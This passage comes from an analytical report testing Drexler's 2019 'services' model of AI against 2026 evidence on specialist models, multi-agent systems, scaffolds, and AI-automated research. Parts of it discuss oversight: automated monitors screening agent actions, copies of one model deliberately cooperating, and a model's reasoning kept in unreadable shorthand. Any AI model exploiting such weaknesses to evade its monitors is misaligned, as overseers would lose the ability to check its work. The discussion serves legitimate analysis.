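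*PsychiatryBench* shows more clearly what medical training adds. MedGemma averaged 78.5% across its psychiatric tasks, close to the 80.2% of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beat nearly all the general models at assigning cases to specific disorders and was among the best on multiple-choice questions about facts. It did less well on open-ended work, scoring 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on chains of related questions, while the best general models scored as high as 96%. Drexler's reasoning would suggest a different pattern, since planning treatment is as much a medical task as naming the disorder. The specialist's advantage is in recall and classification, while a general model's greater size and broader training seem to help more on tasks that depend more on reasoning.

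Researchers who tested models on HIV treatment questions found a similar ranking. MedGemma's larger version often came second, while the other medical models ranked behind several general ones. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, they warn that this is not evidence that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differ in age, training scale and general ability. This also applies to almost every comparison between a large general model and a small medical one.

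### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI ran a cleaner comparison on its own models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1, a general model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. From o1, OpenAI built a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The specialist received further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and a selection procedure that people designed for the contest.

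For each part of each problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped the programs that produced the same outputs on all of them. The system ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, then chose up to 50 programs per problem to submit, the same limit human contestants had. The researchers tuned the penalties on earlier years' problems.

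Specialization improved o1's results in programming contests. In simulated contests on the website Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673. The additional training raised this to 1807, and adding the full hand-designed selection procedure raised it to 2214, better than about 98% of competitors. So about three quarters of the gain came from the selection procedure and one quarter from the training. In the live olympiad, the specialized model, o1-ioi, scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. Choosing randomly among its programs would have scored 156.

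Then OpenAI tested early versions of o3, its next general model, without the contest-specific procedure. Its Codeforces rating was 2724, better than 99.8% of competitors. On the olympiad problems it scored 395.64 out of 600, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI gave it each problem whole, generated about 1,000 answers per problem instead of 10,000 per part, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. During reinforcement learning, o3 had developed its own checking method. For some problems it writes a slow but simple program that is almost certainly correct, and compares the results with those of its fast program.

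Shah had predicted this sequence in 2019, but other differences between the models complicate the comparison. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the version that took the olympiad problems had newer training data, though the contest took place after its training cutoff and the researchers found no sign that it had seen the problems. Specialization gave OpenAI a real lead, and a single new general model erased it. But a specialist built from o3 might have scored higher still, so the results don't show that specialization had stopped helping.

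Olympiad mathematics took a similar course. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which were designed for mathematical proof and worked largely in formal language. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Google had given its model additional mathematical training and some general advice on olympiad problems, so the distinction between specialized and general models is again not perfectly clear.

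### Where specialists remain

*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared language models at sorting patients' requests in a Chinese online hospital. MacBERT, a model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on the hospital's own data, beat both Qwen2.5-7B, a general model about seventy times as large, and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided, because the larger models were given none of the hospital's examples. Still, the result is close to the case Drexler had in mind. Sorting requests means following one hospital's administrative rules, and knowing how a diabetes drug moves through the body doesn't help with that. For a job like this, a hospital has little reason to pay for a general model on every request.

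Protein structure and weather are harder cases for general models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and its GraphCast forecasts the weather from measurements of the atmosphere. Each is a separate network with its own design and data. Training on billions of web pages teaches a model about proteins and storms, but it provides little of what these systems learn from structures and atmospheric records. In the cost model, this is the case where *a* approaches *s* and sharing the broad training saves almost nothing. Drexler still expected in 2023 that services such as protein design, image generation and robot control would continue to use different kinds of networks and training.

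The large laboratories also sell variants for programming and cybersecurity, which were part of their normal range in 2026. These variants start from general models that the laboratories have already trained, as o1-ioi did, so they are evidence that tuning for a task is worth *a*. Supporting Drexler's original claim would require evidence that starting separately is worth *s*.

### Drexler's concession and the verdict

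Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and conceded the main point. He had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, but a single technology could now translate, summarize, hold a conversation, write code and answer medical questions. In 2019 he had also argued that packing broad abilities into one system merely hides the complexity. He now thought language models had undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively.

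Drexler replied that generality makes specialization easier. Companies narrow a general model by training it on material from one field, by reinforcement learning or by prompting, and they get better performance, lower costs and more reliable behavior. The success of MedGemma and o1-ioi supports him. He hinted at the idea in section 39 of his original report, where he suggested that a network trained for a neighboring task could be a good starting point for fine-tuning. But that network would be another specialist, so nobody would need to train a broad model first.

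The claim that task-focused components beat one broad system failed, even though developers had a fair chance to prove it right and several tried. In medicine and competitive programming, specialized training gave models a lead over general models of similar size or the same generation, but larger or newer general models then closed most of the gap. These general models usually used far more computing power, but the claim still fails, because a developer can afford such a training run precisely when its cost is spread over many tasks.

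Drexler's reply reverses the order of his argument, which counts against the milder verdict, "held in a changed form", though the reply could be read as a repair that would earn it. In 2019 he expected broad ability to come from combining narrow systems, but in his revised account the narrow systems come from a broad one. A reader in 2019 would have taken the revised account for the view he was arguing against.

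Two parts of Drexler's reasoning still hold. Unused ability uses compute on every call, so a service with enough calls has good reason to remove it. The sharing of knowledge between tasks also has limits. The evidence against Drexler comes mostly from language, code and mathematics, where tasks have a great deal of knowledge in common, and none of these comparisons tested his own example of one system that both talks wittily and drives well.

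## General models inside systems of many parts

Even if general models beat most specialists, the most capable AI products could still be systems of many parts. Drexler's second claim is that general ability comes from coordinating such parts, and section 38 of his report compares this to how a company works. No single employee could design, finance, build and run a chemical plant, but a company can, because its people know different subjects and do different parts of the work. The managers who coordinate them need little of their specialist knowledge.

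Drexler expected broadly capable AI systems to have a coordinating system that delegates to narrower ones, which may delegate in turn. A high-level service for developing AI, for example, would use one service to choose a network design and another to choose a training algorithm. He thought training one opaque system for the whole job would only hide these divisions.

The coordinator also has to find the right service for each task, which is the purpose of the map of tasks in section 39. A task's position on the map would encode the kind of work (vision, language or planning), the subject (such as a face or a Martian landscape), the output the client wants, and limits on size, speed and risk. Developers could do the matching in advance, by permanently assigning a service to a steady stream of similar tasks, or a running system could look up a service for each new task. A 2017 algorithm could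 already find 100 near neighbors among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor. Drexler concluded that such fluid matching gives developers less need to make any one model broad, because the range of tasks the whole system can handle doesn't depend on how broad each model is.

### One request in 2026

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an AI programming product that checkout has been slow since Tuesday's update and asks it to find out why and fix it. Many products handle a request like this in roughly the following way.

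The product first needs a model, which the customer often picks from a menu or ordinary code selects by a rule. Some products use a router, usually a small separate model, which estimates how hard each request is and sends easy ones to a fast, cheap model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. ChatGPT worked this way when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Routing is the step that most resembles Drexler's map, but the router chooses between models of different price and strength, any of which could attempt the request, rather than between specialists in subjects such as shops or poetry.

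The chosen general model then writes a plan to read Tuesday's changes, measure the delay, find the cause, edit the code and test it. Drexler would call planning a service, but here the same model that plans will also do most of the work that follows.

To read Tuesday's changes, the model produces a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The scaffold, which is ordinary code, checks whether the owner has allowed this action before it runs the tool. Until late 2024, developers mostly had to write a separate connection for every pairing of product and tool. Anthropic then published the Model Context Protocol, a shared format in which providers list what each of their tools does and what inputs it needs. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Most tools are conventional software, such as databases and search engines, but a tool can also be a specialized model, such as an image generator.

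The model chooses a tool by reading the tool descriptions. When there are too many to read, some products search them first, which is close to the lookup that Drexler proposed. He also correctly expected neural networks to use conventional software through interfaces no worse than the ones people use.

If the cause isn't obvious, the main instance may start subagents. One looks for slow database queries, another reads the server logs, and another studies the payment company's documentation. Each is usually an instance of the same model, or of a smaller model from the same developer, with its own instructions and an otherwise empty context (the text the model can take into account). Each returns a short report, so the thousands of lines it read don't enter the main instance's context.

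After the main instance edits the code, the scaffold runs the shop's automated tests, which are ordinary code and don't depend on any model's judgment. Another instance of the same model may be told to review the edit for faults, and a small separate model may screen for dangerous commands. The main instance then explains the change in writing, and the owner accepts or rejects it.

The request passed through a planner, several researchers, a programmer, a reviewer and a reporter, but one general model (perhaps with a smaller model from the same family) filled all of these roles. Separate models handled routing and screening.

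### How errors add up over many steps

The best engineering argument for dividing up long work is that each boundary between parts is a place to check for errors. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each goes wrong with probability *e*, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. The chance of success is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With a hundred steps that each succeed 99% of the time, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now add a checker that catches a share *c* of the errors, and let the system redo those steps correctly. The chance of success becomes

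(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*.

If the checker catches 90% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but using the same model to do the work and review it undermines this assumption. A false belief that caused a mistake can also make the mistake look correct on review. If half of the errors are of this kind and the reviewer misses all of them, but still catches 90% of the rest, the error rate per step is 0.55% and the task succeeds about 58% of the time.

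Errors at different steps may also be correlated, in which case assuming independence underestimates how often the unchecked system succeeds. Suppose a model misreads one request in a hundred, gets every step of that request wrong, and otherwise never errs. It still gets 99% of steps right, but it completes 99% of tasks instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. A reviewer that misreads the same requests would catch none of these errors.

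Voting has the same weakness. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) draws on studies of how agent teams fail and proposes making systems reliable through redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents. If three independent agents did each step and the majority won, a step would fail only if at least two of them erred, which happens in about 0.03% of steps. A hundred steps would then succeed 97% of the time. But three copies with the same blind spot would all choose the wrong answer. An automated test or a model from another developer is therefore a better checker than another copy, even if the copy is better at the task.

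### One agent or several

In the multi-agent research product that Anthropic described in 2025, a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's report that such systems use 15 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, as an ordinary chat. If a team of agents outperforms a single agent but uses many more tokens, its advantage could come from the extra computing rather than from dividing the work.

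Kim and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work alone and the system combines their answers. In centralized teams, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In decentralized teams, the agents message each other directly. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and also let agents message each other. They tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on six benchmarks covering web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line tasks.

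Teams did best where a task splits into parts that don't depend on each other. On financial analysis, the centralized team improved on the single agent by 80.8%. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent succeeded on 30% of tasks, the team would succeed on about 54%. Decentralized teams gained 9.2% on web browsing. On the planning game, where each move limits the next, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

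Kim and colleagues attribute this to the information lost between agents. A single agent has its whole history in one record. A team has to compress that history into messages, which leave things out, and split a fixed token budget, so each agent has fewer tokens left for using its tools. Tasks that required many tools suffered most. Teams of agents working independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, because individual mistakes went straight into the final answer, while teams with an orchestrator that checked the work first amplified them 4.4-fold. This supports Drexler's preference for a coordinator over uncoordinated agents, but it doesn't show that a team is better than one agent.

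The result that matters most for his claim is that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. More tasks will pass that point as models improve. The 45% threshold is only a tendency in the data, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations the researchers had held back. The equal budgets also put teams at a disadvantage, because a company may use subagents precisely to spend more tokens at once and finish sooner.

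Some of the earlier enthusiasm for teams of agents came from tests without any interaction. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, five agents together reached 89%, because voting removes errors when each agent answers once. Over a long task the agents' understandings of the situation diverge, and Kim and colleagues cite a measurement of only 34% overlap after ten interactions.

Drexler's argument depends on sparse links between fields, so it fits financial analysis better than the planning game. Even in financial analysis, the gain came from dividing the labor among instances of general models, whereas Drexler had expected the parts to bring different knowledge.

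### Where teams break down

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of agent teams into fourteen types. Their annotated data grew to more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven software frameworks for building such teams. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 200 runs, about 42% of the failures were specification issues, such as agents ignoring the task or their assigned role. Another 37% came from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking of results.

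Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures, since even an organization of very capable people can fail if it is badly structured. An earlier version of the study, which covered five frameworks and 150 tasks, also tried clearer role definitions and better orchestration. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), these weren't enough either. The study supports Drexler's view that organization matters, but it catalogs failed teams and doesn't measure how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks. Kim and colleagues' ceiling also suggests that better models reduce the need for a team.

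Later researchers applied the same categories to their own agents. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents approved faulty output in 9.1% of the recorded cases but withheld information from each other in only 0.8%, and checking failures strongly predicted task failure. The checker was therefore the weak point, and the reliability calculation depends on it.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such cases among agents estimating probabilities for markets. In one, the agents criticized each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both systems had a step where the mistake could have been caught.

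Most of this evidence comes from teams with one owner and a common workspace, whereas Drexler imagined many services that serve different clients. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that act for different people and hold private information. Some of the failures Cemri and colleagues described, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur among these agents. Others get worse, and new ones appear, because the same act can serve one client and fail another. An economy of services would have to solve these problems as well as the ordinary ones.

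### What the scaffold contributes

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, and its scores compare the number of actions an AI needs with the number people need. One model plays each game from start to finish, so researchers have been able to run unusually clean tests of scaffolds by changing the scaffold and nothing else.

In July 2026, OpenAI changed two settings when running GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of its recent models, on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, a technique known as compaction. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from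 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, soon found a similar effect.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on games it doesn't publish. It used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Astra's scores depended on the harness and on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports:

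| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best run on the Provider Adapter also cost less than the best run on the Standard harness, about $19,000 against $26,000. The technology news site TNW pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

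ARC Prize cautions that the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its own developer designed for it. Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did so. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

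The harness helped enormously, but not by coordinating narrower systems. One model played every game, and the better harness mainly let it retain its earlier reasoning. This is good evidence that a broad model can look incompetent without the right support, but it does little to support the claim that breadth comes from combining parts.

More elaborate scaffolds have a mixed record. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one entry that won the first milestone prize in its 2026 competition had its best run with all the extra machinery switched off. Strands Agents, which makes a general-purpose scaffold, concluded the opposite from its own test, claiming 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with its harness, against an official score of 30.16%. The company was testing its own product, so the figure needs independent confirmation, and the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games.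 Earlier, OpenAI's o3 had done without the hand-designed procedure that its predecessor needed in programming contests. These cases suggest that as models improve, memory and tools stay useful while strategies that people write into the scaffold become less useful, but nobody has yet tested this systematically.

In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. This looks more like Drexler's picture, in which a system builds a narrow service when no existing one covers a task, though here the scale was small and the builder was a general model.

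### Training the parts together

Critics raised a deeper problem in the 2019 online discussion of Rohin Shah's summary. One participant imagined a language model that serves text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator. It would make sense for each service to send its errors back to the language model during training, so that the model improves for all of them. But the services would then form one large trained system, and the boundaries between them would no longer limit what each part learns.

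Shah agreed that systems could fall anywhere between separate services and a fully merged system. He expected merged systems to be harder to interpret because the language model's internal representations would adapt to the other services. This would undermine the safety case for services, which relies on knowing what information each service has and monitoring what passes between them.

Drexler replied, in emails that Shah published with his permission, that any mechanism that could integrate skills inside an opaque agent could also integrate a system of services. He was willing to let services exchange opaque vectors, and to jointly tune services that often work together. But he expected few direct links between subjects as distant as organic synthesis and ancient Greek. Shah suspected that the links look sparse only because human minds are limited. Another participant suggested training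 two networks on different tasks, connecting their inner layers, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections.

General models have since combined all of these subjects in one network, where training can form any useful link between them. The results in medicine and programming suggest that broad training helps a great deal, though they don't measure how much training on Greek improves a model's chemistry.

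Developers now also train models to work with particular scaffolds. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before each action and keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and it runs ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex the same way. This helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in a scaffold that discarded its reasoning. Models therefore don't all work equally well in the same scaffold, which weakens the idea of interchangeable parts.

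The result for Astra also supports Shah's worry about readability. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, and Astra's best score was 37 points lower when it had to rely on visible notes. Even the notes were hard to follow, because Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A person can decode this only by studying the game.

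### Drexler's open agencies

In 2023 Drexler proposed replacing opaque, unitary agents with "open agencies", an arrangement that could survive this objection. Suppose a company wants to build a factory. It gives the goal as a prompt to several generative models, which propose different plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems criticize and compare the plans and help people choose one. Task-focused agents then carry it out in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while independent monitors track the results and prompt revisions. Drexler accepted a single agent for driving a car or playing a board game.

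Drexler added that the model describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, so "division of labor does not imply division of competence". One large model could in principle fill every role. Safety then depends on plans passing from one role to the next in a form that the next role can act on and a critic can reject, and no longer on what each part doesn't know. Drexler thought a poorly explained plan would be a good candidate for rejection.

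This answers much of the 2019 objection, but it is in tension with Drexler's own demand for independent evaluation. If a single model fills every role, the jobs are separate but the judgments are not independent. Drexler thought that different training and prompts could make copies of a model diverse enough. Whether they can is an empirical question, and the answer determines whether a hundred-step task succeeds closer to 58% or 90% of the time. It also affects the risk that copies deliberately cooperate, which is separate from the risk that they make the same mistakes.

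A commenter on the proposal doubted another of its claimed benefits, that people could easily change an agency's goals because the goals are only prompts. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies also consist of many parts, yet outsiders find their goals very hard to change. The commenter wanted specific designs analyzed before anyone assumed this benefit.

Products in 2026 only partly follow the open agency model. Drexler warned against merging planning, project management, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process. In the shop owner's case, a single instance planned the repair, managed the subagents, edited the code and reported on its own work. The automated tests and the owner's approval were separate, but the reviewer was separate only in role.

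The claim that general ability comes from coordinating components held up once Drexler revised it to call for narrower roles instead of narrower systems. The revised claim is still close to the 2019 idea. Drexler's main example then was a company, where people with general abilities do narrow jobs, although he stressed that they had learned different things. He also described coordinators that delegate, use conventional software and have others check the work, and these are now ordinary parts of AI products.

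The repaired claim drops Drexler's explanation of where breadth comes from. Without its tools and subagents, a 2026 product could still translate a contract, explain a diagnosis and write a program, because the general model does these itself. It would lose access to the owner's files, a way to test its work, and much of its ability to keep working on long tasks. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that stable patterns of delegation fitted current developments better than his flat map of services. The repaired claim could still fail if the ceiling that Kim and colleagues found applies to ever longer tasks and one agent with good tools and a good memory outperforms any team.

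## AI improvement through automated research

By 2026 AI products were doing much of the work of building AI. Drexler had predicted in 2019 that this was how the technology would come to improve. In section I.3 of the report he gets there in three steps:

1. If AI keeps advancing, it will gradually automate or speed up every task that people do.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are tasks that people do.
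3. So advances in AI will speed up every part of AI research.

Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion relies on the same feedback loop, but Drexler placed it in the whole process of research and development instead of inside one machine. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and he argued that none of them requires a system that can do everything.

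Drexler's examples from 2017 were modest ones, such as programs that already searched for good network layouts and for better rules for adjusting parameters during training. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time. He thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up research by letting researchers quickly test and combine small new ideas.

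He also argued that nobody would need an agent that rewrites itself. Such an agent would have to be good at building AI before it could become good at everything else. Its developers would already have weaker systems with some of that ability and would naturally use them for particular jobs in their research, so the research would speed up before such an agent existed. Packing the research into one opaque agent afterwards would only make the work harder, since enclosing a process doesn't simplify it.

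The three steps are about individual tasks, and speeding up tasks can do surprisingly little for the whole. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how fast the whole research process can run. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the process would run only 5 times as fast. Drexler expected the share of the work that AI speeds up to approach 100% eventually, but he didn't say when.

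### Learning and use

The services model keeps learning apart from use, so every improvement has to come from a separate development process. Drexler pointed out that a brilliant scientist who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Keeping the two apart lets a developer put far more computing into building a system than any single use would justify, and test a system thoroughly if it won't change after release. Drexler also listed restarting a system from a saved state as one way to control what it retains.

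Memory features have since weakened that control. Chat assistants save facts about their users, and programming agents keep notes on their projects. The scaffold usually stores this text outside the model and adds it to later inputs. The model's parameters stay the same, and deleting the notes returns the product to its released state. But the notes change the product's behavior, so after a year two customers with the same model may have assistants that act quite differently, and the developer has tested neither set of notes.

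Continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing while people use it, would remove the separation between training and use. It is an old research problem, partly because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier. The leading developers still produce their models in distinct training runs. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three unreleased Anthropic models, one that finished training in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

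Drexler was right that improvement would come from central training, though he described it as much slower than use. When a new model comes out every month or two and the previous one helped build it, capabilities improve quickly across the series even though no single model learns quickly.

### What the laboratories report

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which measured nearly all of them itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is the share of lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it may be too low because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic put the share for September above 90% in a stock-market filing, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage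 value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026).

The shares reported elsewhere are much lower, although the available figures are older. Fortune (2026) cites a figure of about 30% from Microsoft's chief executive in April 2025, and a study in *Science* that found about 29% for Python functions written in the United States.

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also built an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, the AI would find a problem, then plan, build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

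Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic derived these shares from internal messages and documents and used its own models to rate the work. No outsider has repeated the rating. The shares also don't measure Claude's contribution to progress, since the remaining tasks may matter most.

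Anthropic's smaller tests suggest which tasks those are. In one, Claude has to make code that trains a small model run faster while still passing the correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. The result depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so it is weak evidence about real training runs, but the comparison with people is fair.

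Another test, by Anthropic, measured models' judgment using 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly. Anthropic showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and its successor's 64% of the time in April 2026. But on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

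In the most ambitious experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on the open question of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had a week and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments and shared their findings, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

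OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, saying in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The measurements behind the claim are OpenAI's own. Its next goal is to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their work advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that METR nevertheless saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The researchers' account fits Anthropic's description of Claude as strong at carrying out well-specified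 experiments and much weaker at choosing goals.

### From more code to faster progress

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company's stock-market filing gives an average of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, modeled what the eightfold increase in code implies for the speed of research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One case from the discussion of his model assumes that coding used to take half of everyone's time, and that each research result needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding then took no time, people could spend all their time on the other work, and the amount of code would only double. Since it grew eightfold, the proportions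 must have changed, and much of the new code probably serves things that nobody would have bothered to do before, such as testing more ideas of average quality.

METR has also made the only independent estimate of the combined effect, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data for eleven weeks, including results for unreleased models, and let them interview about fifteen employees. The report's main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

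Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, but considers this number very uncertain.

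Benchmarks also favor tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Infobae lists both among METR's caveats. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

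Even so, a doubling was more than many informed people had expected. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated a far larger speedup, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had also found that a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

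But even if the employees were right, Amdahl's law could reconcile the two numbers. If AI makes the affected work 12 times as fast and the whole process 1.9 times as fast, the affected work took up only about 52% of the original time. The rest would be the time it takes to run experiments and for people to decide what to try and whether to trust the results.

Anthropic has found that human review of code is now a bottleneck. Its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026). Drexler expected basic research to need so little human intervention that oversight wouldn't slow it, because people could guide and monitor it from outside the main loop. He was largely right about monitoring, but guidance has been much harder to move out of the loop. An automated monitor checks each action Anthropic's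 agents take before it runs, usually within seconds, and a second system that reviews their work afterwards passes only about 50 cases a week to people.

### General agents as the workers

Drexler expected AI research to draw on "diverse, specialized AI tools". He saw AI agents as useful products of this research but not necessary components of it. In 2026 the research is spread over many tasks, as he said, but general agents do them. Whether this confirms his prediction depends on what he meant by calling agents unnecessary.

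A defender of Drexler's view can say that these agents are services, because a person sets the goal, the agent does a bounded job, and the model behind it stays fixed until the next release. The jobs, such as writing code, running experiments, preparing training data and evaluating models, are the separate steps into which Drexler divided AI development. He also expected people to move from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging performance, and Anthropic's engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, records that some experts saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

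A critic could reply that Drexler's report did not account for general-purpose agents that do AI research. Drexler saw little reason for a system that offers translation to also have the abilities of an AI developer. Claude, the general model that Anthropic sells for tasks such as drafting contracts and translating letters, has both. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents running on Claude were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next.

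The critic is right about the tools. Programs that search for network layouts, the kind Drexler had in mind, account for none of the gains that Anthropic and OpenAI report. By 2023, Drexler himself thought the most striking uses of AI in AI development were language models that produced training data for other language models. His word "necessary" makes his claim somewhat easier to defend, since nobody has shown that specialized tools couldn't have done the work. But developers had good reason to use whatever worked, and they chose general models.

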